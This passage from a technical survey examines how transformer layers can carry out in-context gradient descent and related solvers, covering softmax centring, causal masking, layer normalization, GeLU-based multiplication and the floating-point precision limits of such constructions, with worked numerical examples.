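with an error of order $\varepsilon^3$. He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, derive this formula and call the result debiased gradient descent. Each score is $x_i^\top x_{\text{test}}$, so subtracting the mean score has the same effect as subtracting the mean input from every $x_i$. The two heads take a gradient step on centred data.

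In the running example the mean score is 4.5, and the sum is $2 \times (-1.5) + 4 \times 1.5 = 3$ instead of 30. After scaling, the prediction is 0.15 instead of 1.5:

| Factor $\varepsilon$ | Head with $+\varepsilon$ | Head with $-\varepsilon$ | Difference | Prediction (difference × 0.05/ε) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.905 | 2.095 | 1.810 | 0.091 |
| 0.1 | 3.149 | 2.851 | 0.298 | 0.149 |
| 0.01 | 3.015 | 2.985 | 0.030 | 0.150 |

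A smaller $\varepsilon$ brings the result closer to the centred step rather than the uncentred one. It also means subtracting two nearly equal numbers and scaling the difference back up, which magnifies their rounding errors.

### What centring costs

In the extreme case of a prompt with one example, the softmax of the single score is always 1, so both heads return the label and their difference is zero. This pair of heads therefore can't take a gradient step on one example, though linear attention can.

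With more examples, the error that centring adds depends on how far the average of the inputs is from zero. For Gaussian inputs with mean zero, centring has exactly the same effect as removing one example, because $N$ centred points have the same statistics as $N - 1$ uncentred ones. With noiseless data and standard Gaussian inputs and weights, the best single step has an average squared error of $d(d+1)/(N+d+1)$. For ten examples in ten dimensions this is 5.24, and removing one example raises it by 5%, to 5.5. For forty examples in five dimensions the increase is about 2%.

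In the running example, both inputs are positive and centring removes nine tenths of the step. Each layer closes 2.5% of the gap to the true value instead of 25%, so sixteen layers reach 2.0 instead of 5.94. The prediction still approaches 6 with more layers, because these points lie exactly on a line through the origin. Multiplying the learning rate by ten would restore the speed here, but the right correction differs between prompts, and the weights are fixed across them. The hidden vectors in a language model may not average to zero either, so centring could shrink the step substantially there too.

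Centring isn't always a disadvantage. The points $(1, 7)$ and $(2, 9)$ lie on $y = 2x + 5$, so the true value for the input 3 is 11. Repeated plain steps fit a line through the origin with slope 5 and predict 15. Repeated centred steps find the correct slope of 2 but never add the offset back, so they predict 6.

An extra token can remove most of the centring if its value is zero and its score is a constant $b$ in both heads. It adds nothing to the numerators and $e^b$ to each denominator, so $\bar{s}$ in the formula becomes $\sum_i s_i/(N + e^b)$. With $b = 4.6$ ($e^b \approx 100$), the sum in the running example is 29.5 and the prediction is 1.47. The drawback is that $e^b$ dominates the denominator, which then hardly changes with the number of examples. The output therefore grows with the length of the prompt, as it does in linear attention, and scaling the small difference between the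 heads back up takes an even larger factor.

### Trained softmax layers

Von Oswald and colleagues trained softmax layers on their usual task, with ten examples in ten dimensions and inputs drawn uniformly between $-1$ and 1. A single head did not reach the loss of one gradient step, even after they tuned the learning rate and the initialization. Its predictions also agreed much less closely with gradient descent than a linear layer's did. Adding a second head closed much of the gap in loss and improved the agreement, though both remained worse than with linear attention. Their inputs averaged to zero, so centring does little harm in this test of the repair. Losing roughly one example in ten may explain part of the remaining gap.

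The trained weights resembled the proposed repair. The two heads' key-query products had off-diagonal entries of nearly equal size and opposite sign. When von Oswald and colleagues scaled each product by its head's output weight and added the two, these entries cancelled, leaving an almost diagonal matrix, as in Proposition 1.

He and colleagues later found a cleaner version of this pattern. They trained one-layer softmax models on forty noisy examples in five dimensions. Each head had a key-query product close to a multiple of the identity, and an output weight that acted on the label alone, so two numbers were enough to describe it:

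| Model | Factor on the scores | Factor on the output |
|---|---|---|
| One head | 0.52 | 1.42 |
| Two heads | 0.13 and −0.13 | 3.5 and −3.5 |

The single head behaves as a kernel smoother, which predicts an average of the labels, weighted towards those of similar inputs. The two-head model takes a centred gradient step with an effective learning rate of $2 \times 0.127 \times 3.50 \approx 0.89$, very close to the best rate of 0.88 that He and colleagues derive for this problem. Models with more heads learned nearly the same predictor. In one four-head model, two heads shared the negative role and one did almost nothing.

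In their theory, the best two-head model multiplies the scores by an infinitesimal factor and the output by a factor that grows without limit. Training stopped well short of that, with a score factor of 0.13, but the model's error still matched those of both plain and centred gradient descent. With forty examples in five dimensions, the two are expected to differ by about 2%, so matching errors can't show which of them the model computes, and the weights are better evidence.

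The exponential isn't essential. He and colleagues replaced it with $1 + \tanh(x)$, $1 + Cx$ and $(1 + Cx)^2$, keeping the division by the sum, and got effective learning rates between 0.88 and 1.01. Like the exponential, these functions are all roughly linear around zero.

The division in softmax also replaces the fixed factor $1/N$, which tied Proposition 1 to one prompt length. If every example in a prompt appears twice, each copy gets half the original weight and the output is unchanged. He et al. trained models on prompts with forty examples and tested them on prompts with 10 to 100. The softmax models' error kept falling beyond forty examples, while the linear model's began to rise.

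### Using the exponential as a kernel

The two-head repair keeps the scores small so that the exponential hardly matters. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Can Implement Preconditioned Richardson Iteration for In-Context Gaussian Kernel Regression*, instead choose a problem in which the exponential is part of the solution. The problem is kernel ridge regression with the Gaussian kernel

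$$K_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2}{2v^2}\right),$$

which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 with distance, at a rate set by the bandwidth $v$. The prediction for a new input is the sum of its kernel values with the examples, each multiplied by a coefficient $w_i$. The coefficients solve the linear system $(K + \lambda I)w = y$, where $\lambda$ penalizes large solutions.

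If the score between tokens $i$ and $j$ is the exponent in this formula, the softmax weight is $K_{ij}$ divided by the sum of row $i$. Let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of these row sums. One head then computes $D^{-1}Kw$, which is what the following iteration needs:

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,D^{-1}\big(y - (K + \lambda I)w\big).$$

This is preconditioned Richardson iteration, a standard method for solving linear systems. The softmax denominators, which caused the centring error in the two-head repair, are part of the algorithm here.

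The theorem states that a single-head transformer with $2L + 5$ blocks can approximate the exact solution. Three blocks prepare the data, two carry out each of the $L$ iterations, and two produce the prediction. For an error proportional to $\varepsilon$, $L$ grows as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ and the feed-forward width grows as $\sqrt{N/\varepsilon}$. Reducing the error by a factor of 100 therefore takes a fixed number of extra blocks and about ten times the width.

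The width is needed for arithmetic that attention does not perform. The iteration also contains $D^{-1}y$ and $\lambda D^{-1}w$, so each token needs its own row sum, but the softmax has already divided by it. Feed-forward layers recover the missing quantities by approximating $1/x$, $x^2$ and $x/(1-x)$ with piecewise linear functions. The last function is probably used with a dummy token that the construction places at the start of the prompt. If a token contributes 1 to the softmax denominator and the others contribute $S$, its weight is $p = 1/(1+S)$, so $p/(1-p) = 1/S$.

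Each token has $d + 11$ entries: the input, the label, a slot for the coefficient, the squared length of the input, five zeros for intermediate results, two indicators that mark the dummy and the test token, and a constant 1. The squared length is included because $-\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2$ contains the term $-\lVert x_j \rVert^2$, which a dot product of the raw inputs does not supply. The corresponding term for the query is the same for every key and cancels in the softmax.

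The construction uses softmax attention and bounds the prediction error, but it does not solve linear regression. On the running example, with $v = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, exact kernel ridge regression predicts 2.26 for the input 3, while the line gives 6, because the Gaussian kernel pulls predictions towards zero for inputs far from the examples.

Yan and colleagues also trained twelve-layer GPT-2-style networks on such problems and fitted a linear probe at every layer to read out a prediction. Across layers, the prediction errors followed those of preconditioned Richardson iteration more closely than those of gradient descent, Nesterov's accelerated gradient descent or the conjugate gradient method. The step that best matched each layer rose almost linearly with depth between layers 2 and 10 ($R^2 = 0.976$). With linear attention, no single method matched both the error curves and this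 steady progress.

They conclude that such a transformer is better described as a solver of linear systems than as an optimizer of a loss. The distinction is smaller than it sounds, because Richardson iteration is itself gradient descent on the function $\frac{1}{2}w^\top(K + \lambda I)w - y^\top w$. The gradient descent in the comparison minimizes a different loss, with gradient $K\big((K + \lambda I)w - y\big)$, and the extra factor $K$ makes it much slower. The experiment distinguishes between two objectives and two preconditioners, so it is weak evidence against gradient descent in general.

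The match is also behavioural. The comparison allowed up to 200 Richardson steps, but the construction fits only three into twelve blocks. If the trained networks do run this iteration, they must do so more efficiently than the construction in the proof.

### Putting the algorithm in the prompt

With very large scores, softmax attention picks out one token almost exactly. *In-Context Algorithm Emulation in Fixed-Weight Transformers* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses this to look up values in a table. To approximate a dot product, a head attends to the grid entry closest to it and returns the number stored there. A finer grid gives a smaller error.

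For one gradient step, the construction repeats the current weight vector $w$ in every token next to $x_i$ and $y_i$. A single softmax head, preceded by a linear map, can approximate $f(w^\top x_i - y_i)\,x_i$ for any continuous function $f$. If $f$ is the derivative of a loss, this expression is each example's contribution to the gradient, and a further construction approximates the whole step $w - \eta\nabla L(w)$ to any accuracy. This is more general than Proposition 1, which covers only squared error.

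In their main theorem, the prompt encodes the algorithm. The construction starts from a target attention head, for example one that performs a gradient step, and puts all the entries of its three weight matrices into a vector $\omega$. Every token receives $\omega$, a multiple of $\omega$ that depends on the token's position, and a one-hot position code. A two-layer softmax network with fixed weights uses these entries to reproduce the target head's output, so changing the entries changes the algorithm.

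The construction is large even for small problems. With eleven tokens of eleven entries each and a target head with square matrices, it expands every token to 748 entries. The number of heads grows in inverse proportion to the error allowed in the first layer. If the dot products lie in a range of width 2 and the allowed error is 0.01, the formula in the proof sketch gives 45 heads for each row of each matrix, or 1,485 in total.

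Hu and colleagues trained networks to imitate a softmax head, and the mean squared error fell from 3.47 to 0.69 as they increased the number of heads from one to twelve. This supports the trend, but an error of 0.69 is far from arbitrary precision. They acknowledge that some of their choices are non-standard. One of their theorems, on emulating linear regression with a single layer, is weaker than it looks because its wording allows the network to depend on the examples.

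These results concern what a prompt could make a fixed network do. An ordinary few-shot prompt contains examples but no weight matrices, so an earlier part of the model would have to supply $\omega$ or the current $w$.

### Causal masking

Under a causal mask, position $j$ attends only to positions up to $j$. The test token comes last, so it still attends to every example and its first gradient step is unchanged. Errors start in the second layer, because the construction in Proposition 1 stores its progress in the examples' labels, and the first layer now updates each label with a gradient that leaves out all later examples.

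In the running example with a causal mask, the first example attends only to itself, so one layer of linear attention changes its label from 2 to 1.9 instead of 1.5. The second example still receives the correct label of 3. After two layers, the prediction is 2.685, compared with 2.625 without the mask.

The difference looks harmless, but it changes which solution the network approaches. With many layers and a small enough learning rate, the masked network's predictions converge to those of a weight vector built up by one pass through the examples:

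$$w_j = w_{j-1} + \frac{y_j - w_{j-1}^\top x_j}{\lVert x_j \rVert^2}\,x_j, \qquad w_0 = 0.$$

Each update changes the weights just enough to fit the current example exactly. On noiseless linear data in one dimension, this gives the right answer. But if the second label is 5 instead of 4, least squares predicts 7.2 for the input 3, while the masked network approaches 7.5 because its final update fits the last example, however noisy that example is. With the two examples in the opposite order, it approaches 6.

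*How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem with causal masking by running a separate gradient descent at every position. Inputs and labels alternate, and each input token stores its own weight estimate, based on the examples before it. The examples stay unchanged, so the mask doesn't interfere with the updates. The mask also helps, because one pass through the network gives a prediction after every example, not only at the end.

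A position with weights $w$ can compute the gradient at $w$ using the query $(w, -1)$, the keys $(x_j, y_j)$ and the values $x_j$. The dot product of the query and a key is the error $w^\top x_j - y_j$. Guo and colleagues use a normalized ReLU as the attention function, which they take from Bai and colleagues. Two heads of opposite sign recover the error exactly, even when it is negative, because $\text{ReLU}(t) - \text{ReLU}(-t) = t$.

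The construction approximates ridge regression on a learned representation of the inputs. It uses five heads and tokens of $2D + d + 10$ entries, where $D$ is the size of the representation. The number of layers needed after those that compute the representation grows with the logarithm of the desired accuracy, multiplied by a factor that becomes large when the ridge penalty is small.

Guo and colleagues therefore solve the masking problem but not the softmax problem, because they use a ReLU, which does not require small scores or centre the examples. If a pair of softmax heads replaced the ReLU, each position would centre the examples before it, and a position with only one earlier example would learn nothing from it.

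The Richardson construction has the same difficulty with the causal mask as Proposition 1, because each example's coefficient depends on all the others. The networks that Yan and colleagues trained were causal and received alternating tokens, so they can't have been running the construction exactly as written, even where their errors matched those of the iteration.

### Layer normalization

Layer normalization can erase the information that regression depends on. The tokens $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$ have means 1.5 and 3 and standard deviations 0.5 and 1, so both become $(-1, 1)$. The token $(1, 3)$ also becomes $(-1, 1)$, so an attention layer can't distinguish the line $y = 2x$ from $y = 3x$ after normalization. Longer tokens lose a smaller share of their content, but normalization still removes each token's mean and scale.

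Von Oswald and colleagues tested this with linear attention to exclude any effect of the softmax. They trained a one-layer network with normalization before the layer and a two-layer network with normalization only between the layers. Both networks had a higher loss than the same number of gradient steps and matched those steps less closely than networks without normalization did. Extra attention heads did not help much. Von Oswald and colleagues suggest that the averaging destroys information about inputs and labels, as it does in the example above.

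The normalized networks had one advantage, a lower error than gradient descent on inputs much larger than those in training. Normalization limits how much the predictions grow with the inputs. If all inputs are 10 times larger, the labels of a linear function are also 10 times larger, but the prediction of a single gradient step from zero is 1,000 times larger.

A construction can limit the effect of layer normalization by adding a few entries to each token. For example, the token $(x, y, -x, -y, C, -C)$ with $C = 100$ always has mean zero, and its standard deviation is 57.75 for the first example and 57.79 for the second. Layer normalization then divides every token by almost the same number, and the weights can undo that division. The standard tokens of von Oswald and colleagues had ten inputs and one label, with no room for this padding.

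Larger trained networks seem to work well with layer normalization. The networks of Yan and colleagues applied it before each sublayer and had 256 entries per token by default. As the width increased, their error fell rapidly and levelled off near that of exact kernel ridge regression. These networks also had feed-forward layers and were much deeper, so the result doesn't show how they preserve the scale of the data. But it suggests that the losses in the one- and two-layer networks come from their small size as much as from normalization.

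## Multiplication and copying with approximate arithmetic

The construction of Akyürek and colleagues includes most of what Proposition 1 leaves out. Its layers have softmax attention, a causal mask, a feed-forward sublayer with the GeLU activation function, and layer normalization before that sublayer. They have no normalization before attention, whereas *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of hand-written weights for common operations, describes normalization before both sublayers as today's standard.

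A layer built from these parts can't multiply two numbers exactly, and even copying a number unchanged isn't straightforward. The proof approximates both operations using large constants. Increasing a constant always reduces the error in exact arithmetic, but in floating point the error eventually grows again.

### Four primitives and one gradient step

The proof uses four primitives, each of which takes one layer:

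| Primitive | Operation |
|---|---|
| mov | Copies entries from one position to a later one |
| mul | Multiplies two blocks of entries at the same position, read as matrices |
| div | Divides a block of entries by the absolute value of another entry |
| aff | Applies a linear map to each of two blocks, then adds the results and a constant |

All the operations except div use one routine, RAW, short for "read, arithmetic, write". An attention head copies entries from the chosen position into a free slot, and a second head subtracts whatever the slot held before. The feed-forward sublayer then adds these entries to others at the current position, or multiplies them entry by entry, and writes the result. One layer can run several copies of the routine if they use separate entries, which is how dot products are combined into a matrix product.

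For one example $(x_i, y_i)$, the gradient step with learning rate $\alpha$ and ridge penalty $\lambda$ is

$$w' = w - 2\alpha\big[x_i(w^\top x_i - y_i) + \lambda w\big].$$

The table follows the chain for the example $(1, 2)$ and the next input 3, with $w = 0$, $2\alpha = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0$.

| Step | Primitive | Quantity | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | mov | $x_1$, copied to the position of $y_1$ | 1 |
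| 2 | aff | $w^\top x_1$ | 0 |
| 3 | aff | $w^\top x_1 - y_1$ | −2 |
| 4 | mul | $x_1(w^\top x_1 - y_1)$ | −2 |
| 5 | aff | $w$, written into the token | 0 |
| 6 | aff | Gradient including the penalty | −2 |
| 7 | aff | $w'$ | 0.2 |
| 8 | mov | $w'$, copied to the next input | 0.2 |
| 9 | mul | $w'^\top x_2$ | 0.6 |

(In step 6 the appendix subtracts $\lambda w$ where the gradient adds it, so the penalty would enlarge the weights. Changing one sign corrects this.)

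For the first example, only steps 4 and 9 multiply two computed quantities. Step 2 is an aff because the starting $w$ is a constant in the network's weights. After the first example, $w$ is also computed, so step 2 needs a product too. The gradient step never uses div. The paper's second construction uses it to divide by $1 + x_i^\top x_i/\lambda$ when updating the ridge regression solution exactly after each example.

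### Multiplication from the curvature of GeLU

GeLU multiplies its input by $\Phi(x)$, the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. Near zero it is

$$\text{GeLU}(x) = \frac{x}{2} + \frac{x^2}{\sqrt{2\pi}} - \frac{x^4}{6\sqrt{2\pi}} + \dots$$

The square makes multiplication possible, because $(x+y)^2 - x^2 - y^2 = 2xy$. Applying GeLU to the sum and to each number separately cancels the linear terms and leaves

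$$\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\,\big(\text{GeLU}(x+y) - \text{GeLU}(x) - \text{GeLU}(y)\big) \approx xy.$$

(The paper's expansion gives $x^2$ a coefficient twice too large, but this final formula is correct.)

The approximation is accurate only for small inputs. In step 4 of the chain, the factors are 1 and −2, and the formula returns −1.196 instead of −2. Akyürek and colleagues therefore divide both inputs by a large constant and multiply the result by the square of that constant. They call the constant $N$, but it is $C$ below because $N$ already stands for the number of examples.

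They state the error as third order in $x$ and $y$. Yang and colleagues bound it by $\frac{1}{4}(|x|+|y|)^3$, and *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023) gives a similar cubic bound for a version with four hidden units. But GeLU has no cubic term, so the error is smaller than these bounds suggest. From the expansion, the relative error of the product is about

$$\frac{2x^2 + 3xy + 2y^2}{6}.$$

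At $x = y = 0.1$ this is 1.2%, while the bound of Yang and colleagues allows 20%.

Other activation functions are less convenient. The tanh function has no square term, so Akyürek and colleagues obtain one from numerical derivatives, using differences over a step of 0.001. Dividing by this step magnifies every rounding error a thousandfold. For inputs around 0.1, the rounding error would be about 0.06% of the product in float32 and tens of times the product in bfloat16. ReLU has no curvature, so they approximate $x^2$ with straight pieces. With six units, this approximation gives 0.0081 for $x = 0.1$, where the square is 0.01.

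### Truncation against rounding

Akyürek and colleagues remark that their operations can be "as precise as desired (or allowed by system precision)" but do not work out how precise the operations can be at a given system precision. The estimates that follow are not in their paper.

Let $s$ be the size of the inputs after division by $C$. The formula truncates the series, which causes a relative error of order $s^2$, so a smaller $s$ reduces this error.

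Relative rounding error, by contrast, grows as $s$ shrinks. Each GeLU output is about half its input, so its size is of order $s$, and storing it causes an error of order $us$, where $u$ is the unit roundoff. The linear terms then cancel and leave a product of order $s^2$, but the rounding errors remain and are of order $u/s$ relative to the product.

The two errors are equal when $s^3 = u$. The best input size is therefore about $u^{1/3}$, and the relative error there is about $u^{2/3}$:

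| Format | Best input size | Relative error of one product |
|---|---|---|
| float32 | 0.004 | 0.0015% |
| float16 | 0.08 | 0.6% |
| bfloat16 | 0.16 | 2.5% |

These figures are orders of magnitude, and the total error can be about five times as large if all the rounding errors have the same sign. Even so, a product computed this way loses a third of the format's digits. Linear attention in Proposition 1 avoids this loss because it multiplies keys, queries and values directly.

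The next table shows the effect on the product of 1 and −2. In the last column, each GeLU output is rounded to bfloat16 and everything else is computed exactly.

| Constant $C$ | Exact arithmetic | GeLU outputs in bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.196 | −1.194 |
| 8 | −1.979 | −2.017 |
| 64 | −2.000 | −2.037 |
| 512 | −2.000 | −2.507 |
| 1,024 | −2.000 | 0 |

With a divisor of 1,024, the square term is too small to change the stored outputs, which all round to exactly half their inputs and cancel. The loose cubic bounds make this problem worse because they give larger constants than necessary. For inputs up to 1 and an error of 0.01, the bound in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* requires a divisor of at least 333. In bfloat16, the estimated rounding error at that scale is as large as the product.

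The error is larger when the two factors differ in size. The larger factor determines the truncation error, but the relative rounding error is about $u$ divided by the smaller factor. If one factor is ten times the other, the best achievable error in bfloat16 rises from 2.5% to about 11%.

This affects gradient descent because step 4 multiplies the prediction error by the input. The prediction error should shrink as gradient descent proceeds, but the rounding error doesn't shrink with it, because the input stays the same size. With inputs around 1 and the best scale for bfloat16, each entry of the gradient has an absolute error of about 0.025. Once the prediction errors are this small, further gradient descent steps are unlikely to help.

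Some papers build the product from two squares. *Approximation Capabilities of Feedforward Neural Networks with GELU Activations* (2025) uses $\frac{1}{4}\big((x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2\big)$. Each square can come from $\text{GeLU}(z) + \text{GeLU}(-z)$, where the linear terms again cancel. The truncation error is then somewhat smaller, but the best relative error is still of order $u^{2/3}$.

### Copying by adding a large constant

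Softmax attention copies a value from one position to another only approximately, but Yang and colleagues point out that finite precision can make the copy exact. If the scores are far enough apart, the unwanted weights round to zero. In float16, a gap of 17.4 between the highest score and the others is enough.

The copied value still has to pass through the feed-forward sublayer, where GeLU would distort it. For large positive inputs GeLU is almost the identity, so Akyürek and colleagues add a constant first and subtract it afterwards:

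$$\text{GeLU}(C + x) - C \approx x.$$

They do the same with the negative of a slot's old content, which they add to the residual stream to clear the slot before writing to it.

GeLU approaches the identity very quickly. At $C = 6$ and $x = 0.3$ the difference is about one part in a billion, so a larger constant is needed only if $x$ can be very negative. Rounding is the bigger problem. A floating-point format spaces its numbers more widely as they grow, and the sum $C + x$ has to be one of those numbers. Between 4 and 8, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are $1/32$ apart, and between 256 and 512 they are 2 apart. For $x = 0.3$ the result is:

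| Constant $C$ | Spacing of bfloat16 near $C$ | Value returned |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1/32 | 0.3125 |
| 60 | 1/4 | 0.25 |
| 300 | 2 | 0 |

The error grows as $uC$, so the proof's "sufficiently large" constant $C$ erases the value it is meant to preserve. If the network doesn't fully clear a slot, the remainder carries over into later layers.

The paper uses one letter for both the constant it adds and the constant it divides by when multiplying, and both appear in the same layer. The weights could use a different value for each, but they don't have to. For inputs around 1, the best divisor is $u^{-1/3}$, and adding this constant causes an error of about $u \times u^{-1/3} = u^{2/3}$, as large as the error of the product. In bfloat16 the shared constant would be about 6.

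Copying doesn't need the constant at all. Yang and colleagues pass a value through a ReLU layer exactly with two hidden units, using the same identity as the ReLU attention of Guo and colleagues. It also holds for GeLU, because $\Phi(x) + \Phi(-x) = 1$:

$$\text{GeLU}(x) - \text{GeLU}(-x) = x\,\Phi(x) + x\,\Phi(-x) = x.$$

It is exact for every $x$, and its relative rounding error is at most about $u$. In bfloat16 it returns 0.3003 for 0.3. It needs one extra hidden unit for each value.

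### Padding against layer normalization

To keep layer normalization from rescaling each token differently, Akyürek and colleagues add two large entries to the vector:

$$\big(x,\; C,\; -C - S,\; 0, \dots, 0\big), \qquad S = \textstyle\sum_k x_k.$$

The entries now add up to zero, so their mean is zero. The two large entries dominate the standard deviation, which is close to $C\sqrt{2/L}$ for a vector of $L$ entries. Since the standard deviation hardly depends on $x$, the next matrix can undo the division by it with a constant factor.

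The padding introduces an error because the second large entry contains $S$, which changes the standard deviation by a relative amount of about $S/(2C)$. For the token $(1, 2)$ and $C = 100$, this makes the values 1.5% too small. A larger $C$ reduces this error, but then $C + S$ loses digits to rounding. The mean is then no longer exactly zero, and normalization subtracts it, up to $uC/L$, from every entry. In bfloat16, with 512 entries and $S = 3$, the two errors are equal when $C$ is about 440, where each is roughly 0.3% for values around 1. Most of this accuracy comes from the width of the vector, because averaging divides the rounding error by 512.

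The mirrored padding from the previous section, $(x, y, -x, -y, C, -C)$, addresses both errors. The error in the scale is now second order, and for the same token with $C = 100$ it falls from 1.5% to 0.025%. The constants also no longer have to store $S$, so there is no error from rounding it.

General error bounds guarantee little accuracy for the data in a padded vector. *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (2025) bounds the rounding error of a normalization layer, relative to the largest entry of the output, by a small multiple of $u$ plus a term for the long sums. In a padded vector the largest entry is the padding, which is about $C$ times the data, so the bound allows an error of order $uC$ in the data. In floating point the actual error is usually smaller, because dividing an entry by the standard deviation preserves its leading digits.

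The same trick implements div. If the padding is $C$ times a computed number $c$ instead of a constant, normalization divides the rest of the vector by a multiple of $|c|$.

### Fixed-point numbers and float32 accumulation

Fixed-point formats space their numbers evenly, with a constant gap $\Delta$. This reverses the difficulty of two of the tricks:

| Trick | Floating point | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|
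| Product from GeLU | Relative error of about $u^{2/3}$ | Relative error of about $\sqrt{\Delta}$ |
| Adding a constant $C$ | Absolute error of about $uC$ | No loss while $C + x$ stays in range |
| Dividing by a constant $C$ | No loss while $x/C$ stays in range | Absolute error of about $\Delta C$ after scaling back |

Adding a constant loses no precision in fixed point because all numbers have the same spacing $\Delta$. Multiplication loses more accuracy because the product shrinks as $s^2$ with the input size $s$, while the rounding error stays at $\Delta$. With 12 bits after the binary point, the best input size is about 1/8, which gives a relative error of about 1.6%. Padding for layer normalization also loses digits in fixed point because it makes the data small relative to the constants.

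The Intel matrix units that Cui and Liu used add products in float32, but theoretical models of finite precision can be stricter. For example, *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) defines a sum as a chain of additions with rounding after each one.

Accumulating in float32 greatly reduces the rounding error in long sums, such as the dot products in mul. *Stochastic Rounding in Low-Precision Transformer Inference* (2026) gives a worst-case error of order $nu$ for $n$ terms under ordinary rounding. For a thousand terms, this bound is several times the size of the terms in bfloat16, but less than 0.01% of their size in float32.

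It doesn't fix the GeLU product or the added constant. Both lose precision when the activation's output is rounded to bfloat16, which matrix units of this kind require for the input to the second matrix multiplication. The bfloat16 column for the product of 1 and −2 already assumes exact sums, yet it shows an error of 25% at $C = 512$. To reach float32 accuracy, the hardware would have to keep the hidden activations in float32.

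Stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random with probabilities that make the average correct, lowers the error bound for long sums to order $\sqrt{n}\,u$. For the added constant, it helps only on average. The sum $300 + 0.3$ becomes 302 in 15% of cases and 300 in the rest, so every copy is still wrong.

### Gated layers multiply directly

Many recent language models have a different feed-forward sublayer, which contains the multiplication that the GeLU construction has to imitate. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) replaces the first matrix and its activation with the entry-by-entry product of two linear maps. In the SwiGLU variant, one of the maps first passes through the Swish function, $x$ times the sigmoid of $x$:

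$$\text{FFN}(x) = \big(\text{Swish}(xW) \otimes xV\big)\,W_2.$$

*The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use SwiGLU.

Without the Swish, this layer would multiply two entries exactly. With it, two hidden units are enough, by the same identity that copies a value through GeLU:

$$\text{Swish}(a)\,b + \text{Swish}(-a)\,(-b) = ab.$$

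The two terms always have the same sign, so nothing cancels and no scaling is needed. In bfloat16 the relative error is at most about 0.8%, however small either factor is, as long as the numbers stay in range. Published constructions already use such layers. For example, *Trainable Transformer in Transformer* (2023) uses a gated layer to compute entry-by-entry products.

The added constant is harder to supply in gated models. Akyürek and colleagues add it as a bias, but Llama-style feed-forward layers typically have no biases, according to *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026). A constant entry in the residual stream could replace the bias, but a gated layer can copy a value $a$ without adding a constant to it. If $b$ is an entry with the constant value 1, the product formula returns $a$.

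## How many bits the constructions need

The rounding error of a single product depends on the number format, not on the length of the prompt. The rounding error of a sum over the examples does depend on the prompt's length, because each example adds a term. In Proposition 1 this sum is the whole gradient step, so the construction needs more bits as the number of examples $N$ grows.

### Precision regimes

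Theoretical work usually describes precision by how fast the bits per number grow with input length. The table applies the four usual regimes to in-context gradient descent, whose core operation is an average over $N$ examples.

| Regime | Bits per number | Average over $N$ examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unbounded | No limit | Exact for every $N$ |
| Polynomial | Up to a power of $N$ | Exact, even if the number of layers also grows as a power of $N$ |
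| Logarithmic | A multiple of $\log N$ | Exact for a fixed number of layers |
| Constant | Fixed, as in float32 or bfloat16 | Fails once $N$ is large enough |

The middle two rows come from counting bits. Suppose the inputs are vectors of $d$ whole numbers with $a$ bits each. One layer of Proposition 1 multiplies each label by a dot product of two inputs and adds up $N$ such terms. If the network keeps the common factor $\eta/N$ separately, the new labels have about $2a + \log_2(dN)$ more bits than the old ones. With 8-bit inputs, ten dimensions and 1,000 examples, each layer adds about 29 bits. A network that rounds its results needs far fewer bits, but it computes the step only approximately.

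Kolaitis and Sengupta note that unbounded precision can make a transformer much more powerful, and that researchers widely regard it as unrealistic. Theoretical work most often assumes logarithmic precision, which is enough for addition with sensible rounding.

### A running total that stops growing

A running sum of ones in bfloat16 is exact up to 256, then stops growing. The next representable number is 258, so $256 + 1$ lies exactly halfway between 256 and 258. Under the standard rule, ties round to the number whose last significand bit is zero, which here is 256. In general, the sum stops growing at $1/u$, where $u$ is the unit roundoff.

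Uniform attention has a related problem. When all scores are equal, softmax gives each of $N$ tokens the weight $1/N$, which rounds to zero for large enough $N$. The table shows both limits and includes E4M3, an 8-bit format with four exponent bits and three stored significand bits, for comparison.

| Format | Sum of ones stops at | $1/N$ rounds to zero from $N =$ |
|---|---|---|
| E4M3 | 16 | 1,024 |
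| bfloat16 | 256 | $2 \times 10^{40}$ |
| float16 | 2,048 | 33,554,432 |
| float32 | 16,777,216 | $1.4 \times 10^{45}$ |

The significand determines when the sum stops growing, and the exponent mostly determines when the weight rounds to zero. In bfloat16, the sum therefore stops growing after a few hundred terms, but the weight stays above zero at any practical context length. In a fixed-point format with 12 bits after the binary point, the uniform weight rounds to zero at 8,192 tokens.

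A total can also stop too high. In *On the Expressive Power of Floating-Point Transformers*, Park, Park and Hwang (2026) work out what happens when the repeated term is the next number above 1, which is 1.0078 in bfloat16. Beyond 256, each addition rounds up to a full step of 2. The total reaches 512 after 383 additions and stops there, although the exact sum at that point is 386.

Both effects appear in the running example if the prompt repeats the points $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$ many times. For the test input 3 the terms of the attention sum are $-6$ and $-24$ in turn, and with $\eta = 0.1$ one gradient step should always predict 1.5. If only the running total is in bfloat16, the predictions are:

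| Examples | Exact total | Total in bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.5 | 1.54 |
| 512 | 1.5 | 1.59 |
| 1,024 | 1.5 | 0.80 |
| 4,096 | 1.5 | 0.20 |

The total stops changing at $-8192$ after 514 examples, but the factor $1/N$ keeps shrinking, so adding more examples pushes the prediction towards zero. Multiplying by $1/N$ before adding does not help, because it shrinks the terms and the total by the same factor.

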